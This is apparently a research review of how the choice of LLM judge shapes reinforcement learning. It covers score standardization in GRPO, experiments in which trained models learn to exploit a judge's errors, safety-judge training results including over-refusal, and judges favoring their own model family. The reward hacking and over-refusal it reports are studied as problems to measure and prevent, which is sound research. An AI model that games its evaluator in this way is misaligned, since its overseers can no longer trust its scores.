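A judge used during reinforcement learning scores responses that did not exist when the developer chose that judge. Each training step changes what the model writes, so two judges that agree on the first batch of responses may disagree a few hundred steps later. In some experiments, changing the judge made almost no difference, but in others the model kept its accuracy with one judge and lost it with another.

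### One changed verdict, four changed scores

After subtracting the group's average from each response's score, GRPO usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

standardized score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the wifi prompt four times. The first response is a one-line refusal, the second refuses but explains how to secure a home network, and the other two give hacking instructions. A judge that marks safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0 returns 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the standardized scores are +1, +1, −1, −1, and training favors both refusals equally.

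Another judge also rejects the second response, so its verdicts are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is now 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first response gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The judges disagreed about one response, but all four scores changed. Training now pushes harder toward the one-line refusal, and it discourages the useful refusal as much as the hacking instructions. Over many prompts, this would teach the model to refuse curtly.

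A judge that lowers every score by the same amount has no such effect, because the average falls by that amount too. Halving every score also makes no difference, because of the division. (Some versions of GRPO skip the division, so halving the scores halves the push.) A change in ranking does affect training. Scores of 2, 6, 8 and 8 become −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. A judge that gives 2, 8, 6 and 8 is no harsher on average, but training now favors the second response and gives the third no push.

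The model learns nothing from responses that all receive the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) extends this to rewards that combine a judge's score with a program's check. If the judge gives every response the same score, only the program's check ranks them. When scores differ only slightly, standardizing enlarges the differences. Scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.96 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and 0 do.

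### Why training finds the judge's errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors multiply the useful part of the training signal by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A judge that accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones has a J of 0.7, so the model still learns to produce good responses, but more slowly. When the two error rates are equal, J equals the factor by which randomly reversed labels weaken DPO. Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

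Errors that depend on some feature of the response are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the model writes eight bad responses to a hard prompt and the judge wrongly accepts one. That response gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the mistake pushes the model harder than any correct verdict did in the wifi example. If the judge erred by chance, other responses will benefit on later prompts and the effects will largely cancel. But if it erred because the response sounded confident, training makes the model sound confident more often, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

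In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers built such errors into an automatic checker. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker made this error only 80% of the time the word appeared, training slowed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the error. An inconsistent judge may therefore be harder to exploit than one that makes the same mistake every time.

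*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to language-model judges to see when a model begins to exploit them. A live judge's scores can also carry hidden traits into the trained model, as *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

### Seven judges for one small model

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, where a program can check whether the judge was right. Wang tried seven judges in turn, with the same instructions and training recipe. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer.

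In the table, AUC is the probability that a judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one. Wang measured it before training. The next two columns show the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training and in steps 101 to 150, using a cutoff where it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. Before training, the model solved 33% of the test problems.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong solutions accepted before | Wrong solutions accepted later | Accuracy at step 150 |
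|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The model's final accuracy was 33% with one judge and 2% with another, with nothing else changed. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the judge, the trained model solved 9% of the test problems, yet the judge accepted practically all of its answers. Even with the best judge, accuracy only stayed where it had started. Rewarding answers that were actually correct, rather than those a judge accepted, did not clearly help this small model either. It did raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, a gain that no judge reproduced.

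The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were ordinary and fluent. In one that Qwen2.5 7B accepted, the larger trained model got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Across all 12 pairings of judge and trained model, judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less (rank correlation −0.69). But AUC is only a rough guide, since Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B had almost the same AUC, yet the model finished at 11% with one and 2% with the other. Size is no better a guide across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong solutions. All these judges were small and gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so larger reasoning judges might be harder to exploit.

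### Changing the judge in safety training

No program can check whether a response is safe, which makes a safety judge's errors harder to find. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text, as a live safety judge. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was harmful. For other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal. Judging a full training run cost about $2.

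Their protocol has four stages. Before training, the researchers settle the wording of the questions and use 100 human-labeled responses to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of the judge's verdicts are correct. The threshold for Jev was 0.93. They then test the judge on a larger set of human-labeled responses to learn which way it errs and whether other judges make the same errors. During training, two other judges check whether the model is increasingly producing harmful responses that the training judge confidently passes. Finally, people label a sample of responses from late in training.

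After a judge's version is updated, a developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the threshold still works. A new judge has to go through all four stages. The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on their results with Jev, so the protocol still needs testing on other judges.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. At comparable settings, the guard classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed 29 and 33. Each missed about half of the 30 responses that Jev passed, whereas Llama Guard would have missed only about three of them if its errors were independent of Jev's. Switching to either classifier would therefore have fixed about half of Jev's misses and added a similar number of new ones. Shared errors also limit what a vote among judges could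 correct.

Updating Jev changed its judgments far less than replacing it would have. The researchers rescored 4,324 items with the new version for 14 cents, and the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of them, depending on the dataset. The old version had 30 confident misses and the new one had 29. But the researchers trained Llama with the old version and Qwen with the new one, so they did not measure how the update would affect training for the same model.

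### Two seeds for every judge

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 300 steps under several rewards, using two random seeds for each. The table gives each seed's result at the last step. Attack success is the share of 300 HarmBench requests that drew a harmful response, and over-refusal is measured on OR-Bench's harmless requests. The last column shows how often an evaluation judge preferred the trained model's answers over the starting model's on general instructions.

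| Trained model and reward for harmful prompts | Attack success | Over-refusal | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev, yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| WildGuard, probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, yes or no | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
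| Jev, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| Jev, probability, plus a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Jev, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, yes or no | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |
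| Jev, probability, plus a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Every run lowered attack success, though one barely did. Two seeds with the same judge often differed as much as two judges did. After training with WildGuard, Llama refused 59.1% of the harmless requests with one seed and 19.6% with the other. A developer who compared WildGuard with Jev on only the first seed would conclude that WildGuard makes a model far more cautious, but would see little difference on the second.

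With both seeds, the models trained with WildGuard gave better answers to general instructions than those trained with Jev, but did worse on StrongREJECT, a second set of harmful requests. Their harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT were 0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.009 and 0.013 for the models trained with Jev's probabilities and 0.018 for the starting model. Attack success on HarmBench was no higher with WildGuard than with Jev, so HarmBench alone would not have revealed this difference in harmfulness.

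The cleanest comparison between Jev and GPT-4o mini is on Llama, where one or the other gave yes-or-no verdicts on harmful prompts and Jev scored refusals on the rest in both cases. With both seeds, attack success was about nine or ten points lower with GPT-4o mini than with Jev, and over-refusal was higher. But this result depends on when training stops. With GPT-4o mini's second seed, attack success was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at the end. At step 200, GPT-4o mini did better than Jev with one seed and worse with the other.

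On Qwen, replacing Jev's probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o mini had the opposite effect, raising attack success and lowering over-refusal. The judge and the type of score both changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Using GPT-4o mini to judge only the responses in Jev's uncertain range made Llama refuse many more harmless requests, probably because GPT-4o mini flags too many harmless responses. In a human-labeled sample, it flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses in that range, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%.

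Training with Jev's probabilities alone made both models less helpful. Llama's answers to general instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 with one seed and 283 with the other. Adding a helpfulness reward on the other prompts improved the answers more than any change of judge did.

### Probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts

A model can become safer by most measures and still produce more of the harm that its judge misses. Lee and colleagues therefore counted the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, using the guard classifier Qwen3Guard to decide which were harmful. In the main Llama run with the probability reward, harmful responses to harmful prompts fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, and those that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Jev's confident misses made up a larger share of the remaining harm, because training was faster at removing harm that Jev could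 detect. But the number of these misses still fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities.

When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge, confidently passed harm on Llama rose from 2.41% to 3.93% with one seed and from 2.00% to 3.74% with the other. Attack success still ended below the starting model's, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted this reward.

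Standardizing the scores may explain this. Suppose Jev gives one response a 6% probability of being harmful and another 1%. If the rewards are based on these probabilities, the responses get 0.94 and 0.99, and standardizing turns that small gap into a large preference for the safer response. With yes-or-no verdicts, both get 1, so the model isn't trained to prefer either one. For Llama, all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward in 92% of groups with yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 70% to 75% with probabilities.

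WildGuard's probabilities gave a less clear result. Confidently passed harm did not increase according to Qwen3Guard, one of the two reference judges. According to the other, gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% with one seed and by less, within the margin of error, with the other seed. Most of the responses behind this rise began as refusals but then provided what the user had asked for, and Qwen3Guard rarely flagged them. A trained model's apparent safety can therefore depend on the evaluation judge as well as the training judge.

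Human labels did not settle the matter. Two annotators labeled 200 responses from late in two other Llama runs that used Jev's probabilities, and one designated annotator's label decided disagreements. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% of these had a final label of "harmful", so by that measure Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated Jev's misses. But the two annotators never both labeled a confidently passed response harmful, and their kappa was 0.21, far below the agreement among most of the AI judges in earlier studies.

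Jev confidently passed ten responses that were harmful by that final label. GPT-4o mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, the same response. Replacing Jev with a much stronger judge would therefore have changed few of these verdicts, although some of the ten may not have been errors.

### Similar judges, different models

Developers can try to predict which judge will hold up in training by measuring beforehand how often each candidate agrees with people or with a stronger judge. This test worked in an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with written criteria, using either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge during training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with a reference panel of three stronger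 models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and compared its verdicts with those of three reference judges. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

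The better judge could not make up for gaps in the criteria. When strong judges compared responses without the criteria, they preferred those of the starting model to those of the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded responses for what they included.

Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with a stronger judge was a poor guide to how well it worked in training, even between reasoning judges of the same size. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning, scored 85.9 for agreement. Another, which had learned only from a reward for matching the stronger judge's scores, reached 85.1. Models trained with the second judge scored well only with that judge, unlike models trained with the first. When a judge without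 reasoning received criteria written by the stronger judge, its agreement reached 89.7, but it did no better in training.

One of the models that had learned to exploit both its own judge and the stronger one was based on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1, which played no part in its training, also preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The rapid rise in scores began only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter trial would have missed it.

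A less accurate set of judgments can produce a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with either Qwen2.5 3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge, and had a larger model grade the results. When the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, switching to gpt-oss-20b raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's scores by 1.2 to 3.2 points on four medical and science tests, but changed Qwen3 1.7B's scores by less than a point in either direction.

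The judges then gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts. With gpt-oss-20b, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, but they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings created fewer ties, so the model could learn from more groups of responses.

A judge can produce many more ties with little effect on the trained model's test scores. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3 1.7B's medical responses without writing explanations, all eight responses tied in 39% of groups, compared with 6% when it wrote an explanation before each verdict. The models trained with these two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on both medical tests.

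### Different judges, similar models

*QUBRIC* compares three judges and finds similar results with each, which shows that the choice of judge during reinforcement learning can matter little under favorable conditions. The table gives the scores, all for Qwen2.5 32B.

| Judge during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench, legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
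| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge produced the best model on two of the three tests, and scores for models trained with different judges never differed by more than two points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge for the evaluations that needed one, but the model trained with it did not score highest.

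These judges differed in strictness when they applied a single criterion. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected 1, while Sonnet wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18. GRPO may have cancelled much of this difference.

The criteria also left the judges little to interpret. One required the response to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check without knowing any chemistry. The standard training run lasted only 60 steps, which gave the model little time to discover the judges' errors.

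Even so, Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and the model trained with it more often reached the maximum length before finishing an answer. The averages don't show this effect of the choice of judge.

### When agreement predicts the result

A judge's agreement with the reference, measured before training, is most useful for predicting the outcome when the gap between judges is large. It predicted the outcome when one judge agreed on 76% to 83% of criteria and the other on 92%, but not when two judges scored 85.1 and 85.9. In earlier work on reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) similarly found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also warns that accuracy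 alone may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

The choice of test responses also matters. Wang, and Mahmoud and colleagues, tested their judges on responses from the models they were about to train. Liu and colleagues used responses from a pool of other models, and those responses may have contained few of the errors that their trained models later exploited. Testing on the model's own responses is more relevant, but the result becomes outdated as training changes those responses. In Wang's experiment, the judges Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B accepted 27% or 28% of wrong solutions at first, and later accepted 86%, 76% and 89%, respectively.

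An agreement score also counts every error equally, but one rare error that the model can exploit may do more damage than many random ones. So a judge that agrees with people slightly less often can be the better choice for training.

An agreement score measures how often a judge's verdicts match human labels, but not how the developer turns the judge's output into rewards. Lee and colleagues made one reward from Jev's probabilities and another from its yes-or-no verdicts. Both rewards would have had the same agreement score because they came from the same judge. But when they were used to train Llama, the harmful output that Jev confidently passed fell with one reward and rose with the other.

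## Does a judge favor models from its own family?

Judges often rate responses from their own model family higher than judges from other families do. The gap is usually a few percentage points, but it varies by family, and some judges show no gap or rate their own family lower. Nearly all the measurements come from judges used for evaluation, so they show the effect on a model's score directly but give only indirect evidence of how a judge from the same family changes a model in training.

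### Three ways a judge can be related

| Relatives | Example | What the relation can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge and trained model | Qwen3-32B scoring Qwen2.5 32B in *QUBRIC* | Rewards, because the judge may overlook errors that both models make |
| Judge and author of the training responses | GPT-4o comparing its own responses with phi-4's | Labels, if this is the training judge, or the final score, if it is the evaluation judge |
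| Training judge and evaluation judge | gpt-oss-120b labeling LLM-jp-4's preference pairs, GPT-5.4 evaluating the result | Measured improvement, because the evaluation may reward the training judge's mistakes |

A project can have one of these relations without the others. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the live judge. The judge and the trained model came from different developers, but the model had first learned the rules from documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, which is in the same family as the judge.

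Favoritism toward the trained model partly cancels out in GRPO, because a bonus given equally to every response has no effect. The bonus matters only if some responses get more of it than others, for instance because their wording is more typical of the family. Favoritism doesn't cancel out when a judge compares a response from its own family with one from another family, as GPT-4o did for phi-4. Shared errors don't cancel out either. If the judge and the trained model have both learned the same false fact, the judge will reward responses that repeat it.

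### Favoritism or better answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. It is hard to measure whether the texts are equally good, and a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that, on tasks with checkable answers, stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Judges still favored their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering. Having judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

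A judge that can't solve a question may pick wrong answers no matter who wrote them, so even a preference for its own wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how strongly a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how strongly it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

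Open-ended responses have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. They collected responses from nine models to 596 prompts, had trained annotators and the same nine models score them, and fitted a regression that amounts to this:

judge's score = judge's usual level + b × human score + bonus for own responses + bonus for relatives' responses

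Here b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. In the researchers' example, b is 0.8 and the bonus for the judge's own responses is 0.25. If people rate two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives its own response 0.65 and the other 0.40.

As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than the human scores warranted. The effects were small, around 0.02 for self-preference, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so 0.02 was enough to change which of two leading models ranked higher.

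### Holding the responses fixed

Another method, which needs no human ratings, is to have different judges compare the same responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four families of open models, with two sizes of model in each. Each family's judge compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The responses from a judge's own family came from the other model in that family, so no judge scored its own responses.

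The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting ties as half a win.

| Family | Wins under its own family's judge | Wins under the other three judges | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average lift was 6.7 points. After accounting for response quality, the Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families equally. Simply comparing how often each judge preferred its own family's responses with how often it preferred other families' would be misleading, because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, according to the whole set of judges. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's responses 62.0% of the time and other families' responses 46.0% of the time on average, an apparent bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge's apparent bias was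 about zero.

Human labels supported the result. The estimated family effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on 248 pairs where two annotators agreed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The average lift fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties, which hides any favoritism in them.

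If the same increase appeared in preference data that paired responses from the judge's own family with responses from other models, the judge's family would win about seven more pairs in every hundred. Those flips would all favor the same family, so they would not partly cancel out as scattered flips do.

Judges can still favor their own family when they grade against written criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, where each answer has its own list of medical criteria. Gemma judges overrated Gemma models, and the smallest Gemma judge overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their family, in line with Spiliopoulou and colleagues' result. Bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction.

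Not every judge favors models from its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred feedback from Qwen models 2.78% less than the other judges did.

### Why familiar text might win

A judge could favor models from its own family because it recognizes their writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models with stronger self-preference were also better at identifying their own text. Judges can favor their own responses without being told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and showing or hiding the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%.

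A simpler explanation is that judges favor familiar wording. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in a text, and text like its own gets higher probabilities. Awuni and colleagues measured the probabilities the judge assigned to every response. The typical probability per fragment was about 50% for responses from the judge's own family and 25% for those from other families. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused the favoritism, since whatever makes a response familiar could also make it better by the judge's standards.

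The remaining effect could arise because models from one developer often learn from overlapping data and similar instructions about what a good answer looks like. A judge may then favor a model from its own family for meeting standards that both were taught but that people may not share.

A judge can also learn to favor responses from a model outside its family if it is trained on that model's evaluations, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A developer who trains a judge on GPT-4's verdicts should therefore expect it to favor GPT-4's responses, whatever base model it started from.

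### Preference leakage

A model can also pick up the features that a judge favors by training on text written by that judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues call the resulting inflation of scores preference leakage. They distinguish three cases: the judge and the model that writes the training text are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same family.

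In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started with versions of Mistral and Qwen that had no assistant training, to avoid traces of other models' answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models, or students, against each other on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

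The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under the related judge with its average under both judges. For the student trained on GPT-4o's answers, with Gemini as the other judge, the calculation is:

(win rate under GPT-4o − average of both win rates) / average of both win rates

The researchers do the same for Gemini's student, with Gemini as the related judge, and average the two results. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, so its part of the score is 10 / 50, or 20%. Gemini's student wins the remaining comparisons, 40% under GPT-4o and 60% under Gemini, which also gives 20%, so the preference leakage score is 20%.

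| Writers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched student models, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of the time under its related judge and 38% under the other judge. A difference that large would decide most comparisons between similar models.

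Both large scores involve Gemini, however. Because one student's wins are the other's losses, a large score shows that each judge favors its related student more than the other judge does, but not which judge is biased. Bias in Gemini alone could therefore explain both scores. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since GPT-4o and Llama may reward the same features in a response.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation, using only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

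| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer derived from judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer derived from judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the derived case, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, which were then used to train a fresh Mistral model. The judge's influence was almost as strong after this extra step. It was much weaker within a family. The judges from the same series were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older judges were also less capable, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the drop to 2.8%.

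Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a response was correct 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also increased with the share of training text from the related model, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

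These experiments measure how much a judge favors a model trained on text written by a model related to the judge. They don't test what happens when a related judge supplies the training labels. LLM-jp-4's training is closer to the experiments than most recipes are, because one OpenAI model wrote most of its early training answers and another evaluated its conversation.

In a variation closer to AI feedback, the students first learned from text written by people, then sampled two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini labeled the better one for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, far below the 23.6% from imitating a judge's answers. But each training judge was also an evaluation judge, and a model trained on GPT-4o's labels should do better with GPT-4o than with Gemini even if neither judge favors its own family.

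### Related judges in training

Experiments that trained models with a judge from their own family show no consistent advantage or harm. In Wang's test of seven judges on a small Qwen model, the model exploited a Qwen judge least, but another Qwen judge was one of the two it exploited most. Tsai and colleagues' Llama and Mistral models had lower win rates when a larger model from the same family labeled their responses than when GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o was also the evaluation judge. In *QUBRIC*, a Qwen model improved about equally with Qwen and Claude judges.

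None of these experiments isolates the effect of family, because the judges also differed in size, accuracy and strictness. Those differences could hide a family effect of a few points. A better test would match related and unrelated judges on accuracy, train models with each, and have people or judges from a third family evaluate those models.

### Three judges for one benchmark

Changing the evaluation judge can change which model wins. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models offer useful help that the user has not asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring criteria and judged the responses, and GPT-5.5 came first. To check for favoritism, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 judge the same responses from seven models on 50 of the 198 dialogues. The table shows the overall scores of four of these models.

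| Tested model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **69.2** | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | **63.3** | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | **62.7** |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each scored highest with the judge from their own family (in bold), about five to seven points above their average with the other two judges. Differences in the judges' general leniency don't explain this, because the four tested models from other families averaged between 54.5 and 56.7 with every judge. Each score has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, so the pattern across all three models is more convincing than any single gap.

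GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first under Claude and Kimi, the two judges from outside GPT-5.5's family. On the narrower measure of adding something useful on turns where the user had indicated that the task was finished, GPT-5.5 ranked first under all three judges. Its lead over the runner-up was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. Even the leads under Claude and Kimi may include some favoritism, since all three judges applied criteria that GPT-5.4 had written.

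Other rankings barely change with the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming human feelings. Replacing the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96). The Claude judge also did not rank Claude models first. It found violations in 13.8% of checks for xAI's Grok 4.7 and in about 30% for the Claude Opus models.

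This is good evidence that family bias did not produce the ranking, but weaker evidence that the judge had no such bias. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, so a judge could favor models from its own family by several percentage points without changing their ranks much. In *ProactBench*, the top models were close enough for a similar bias to change which one came first.

### Do safety labels show the same favoritism?

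There is little evidence on whether judges favor their own family when they label safety. Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out potentially harmful prompts, and Awuni and colleagues used general chat prompts. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It tests how models respond to risks to children, such as grooming and emotional dependence on AI.

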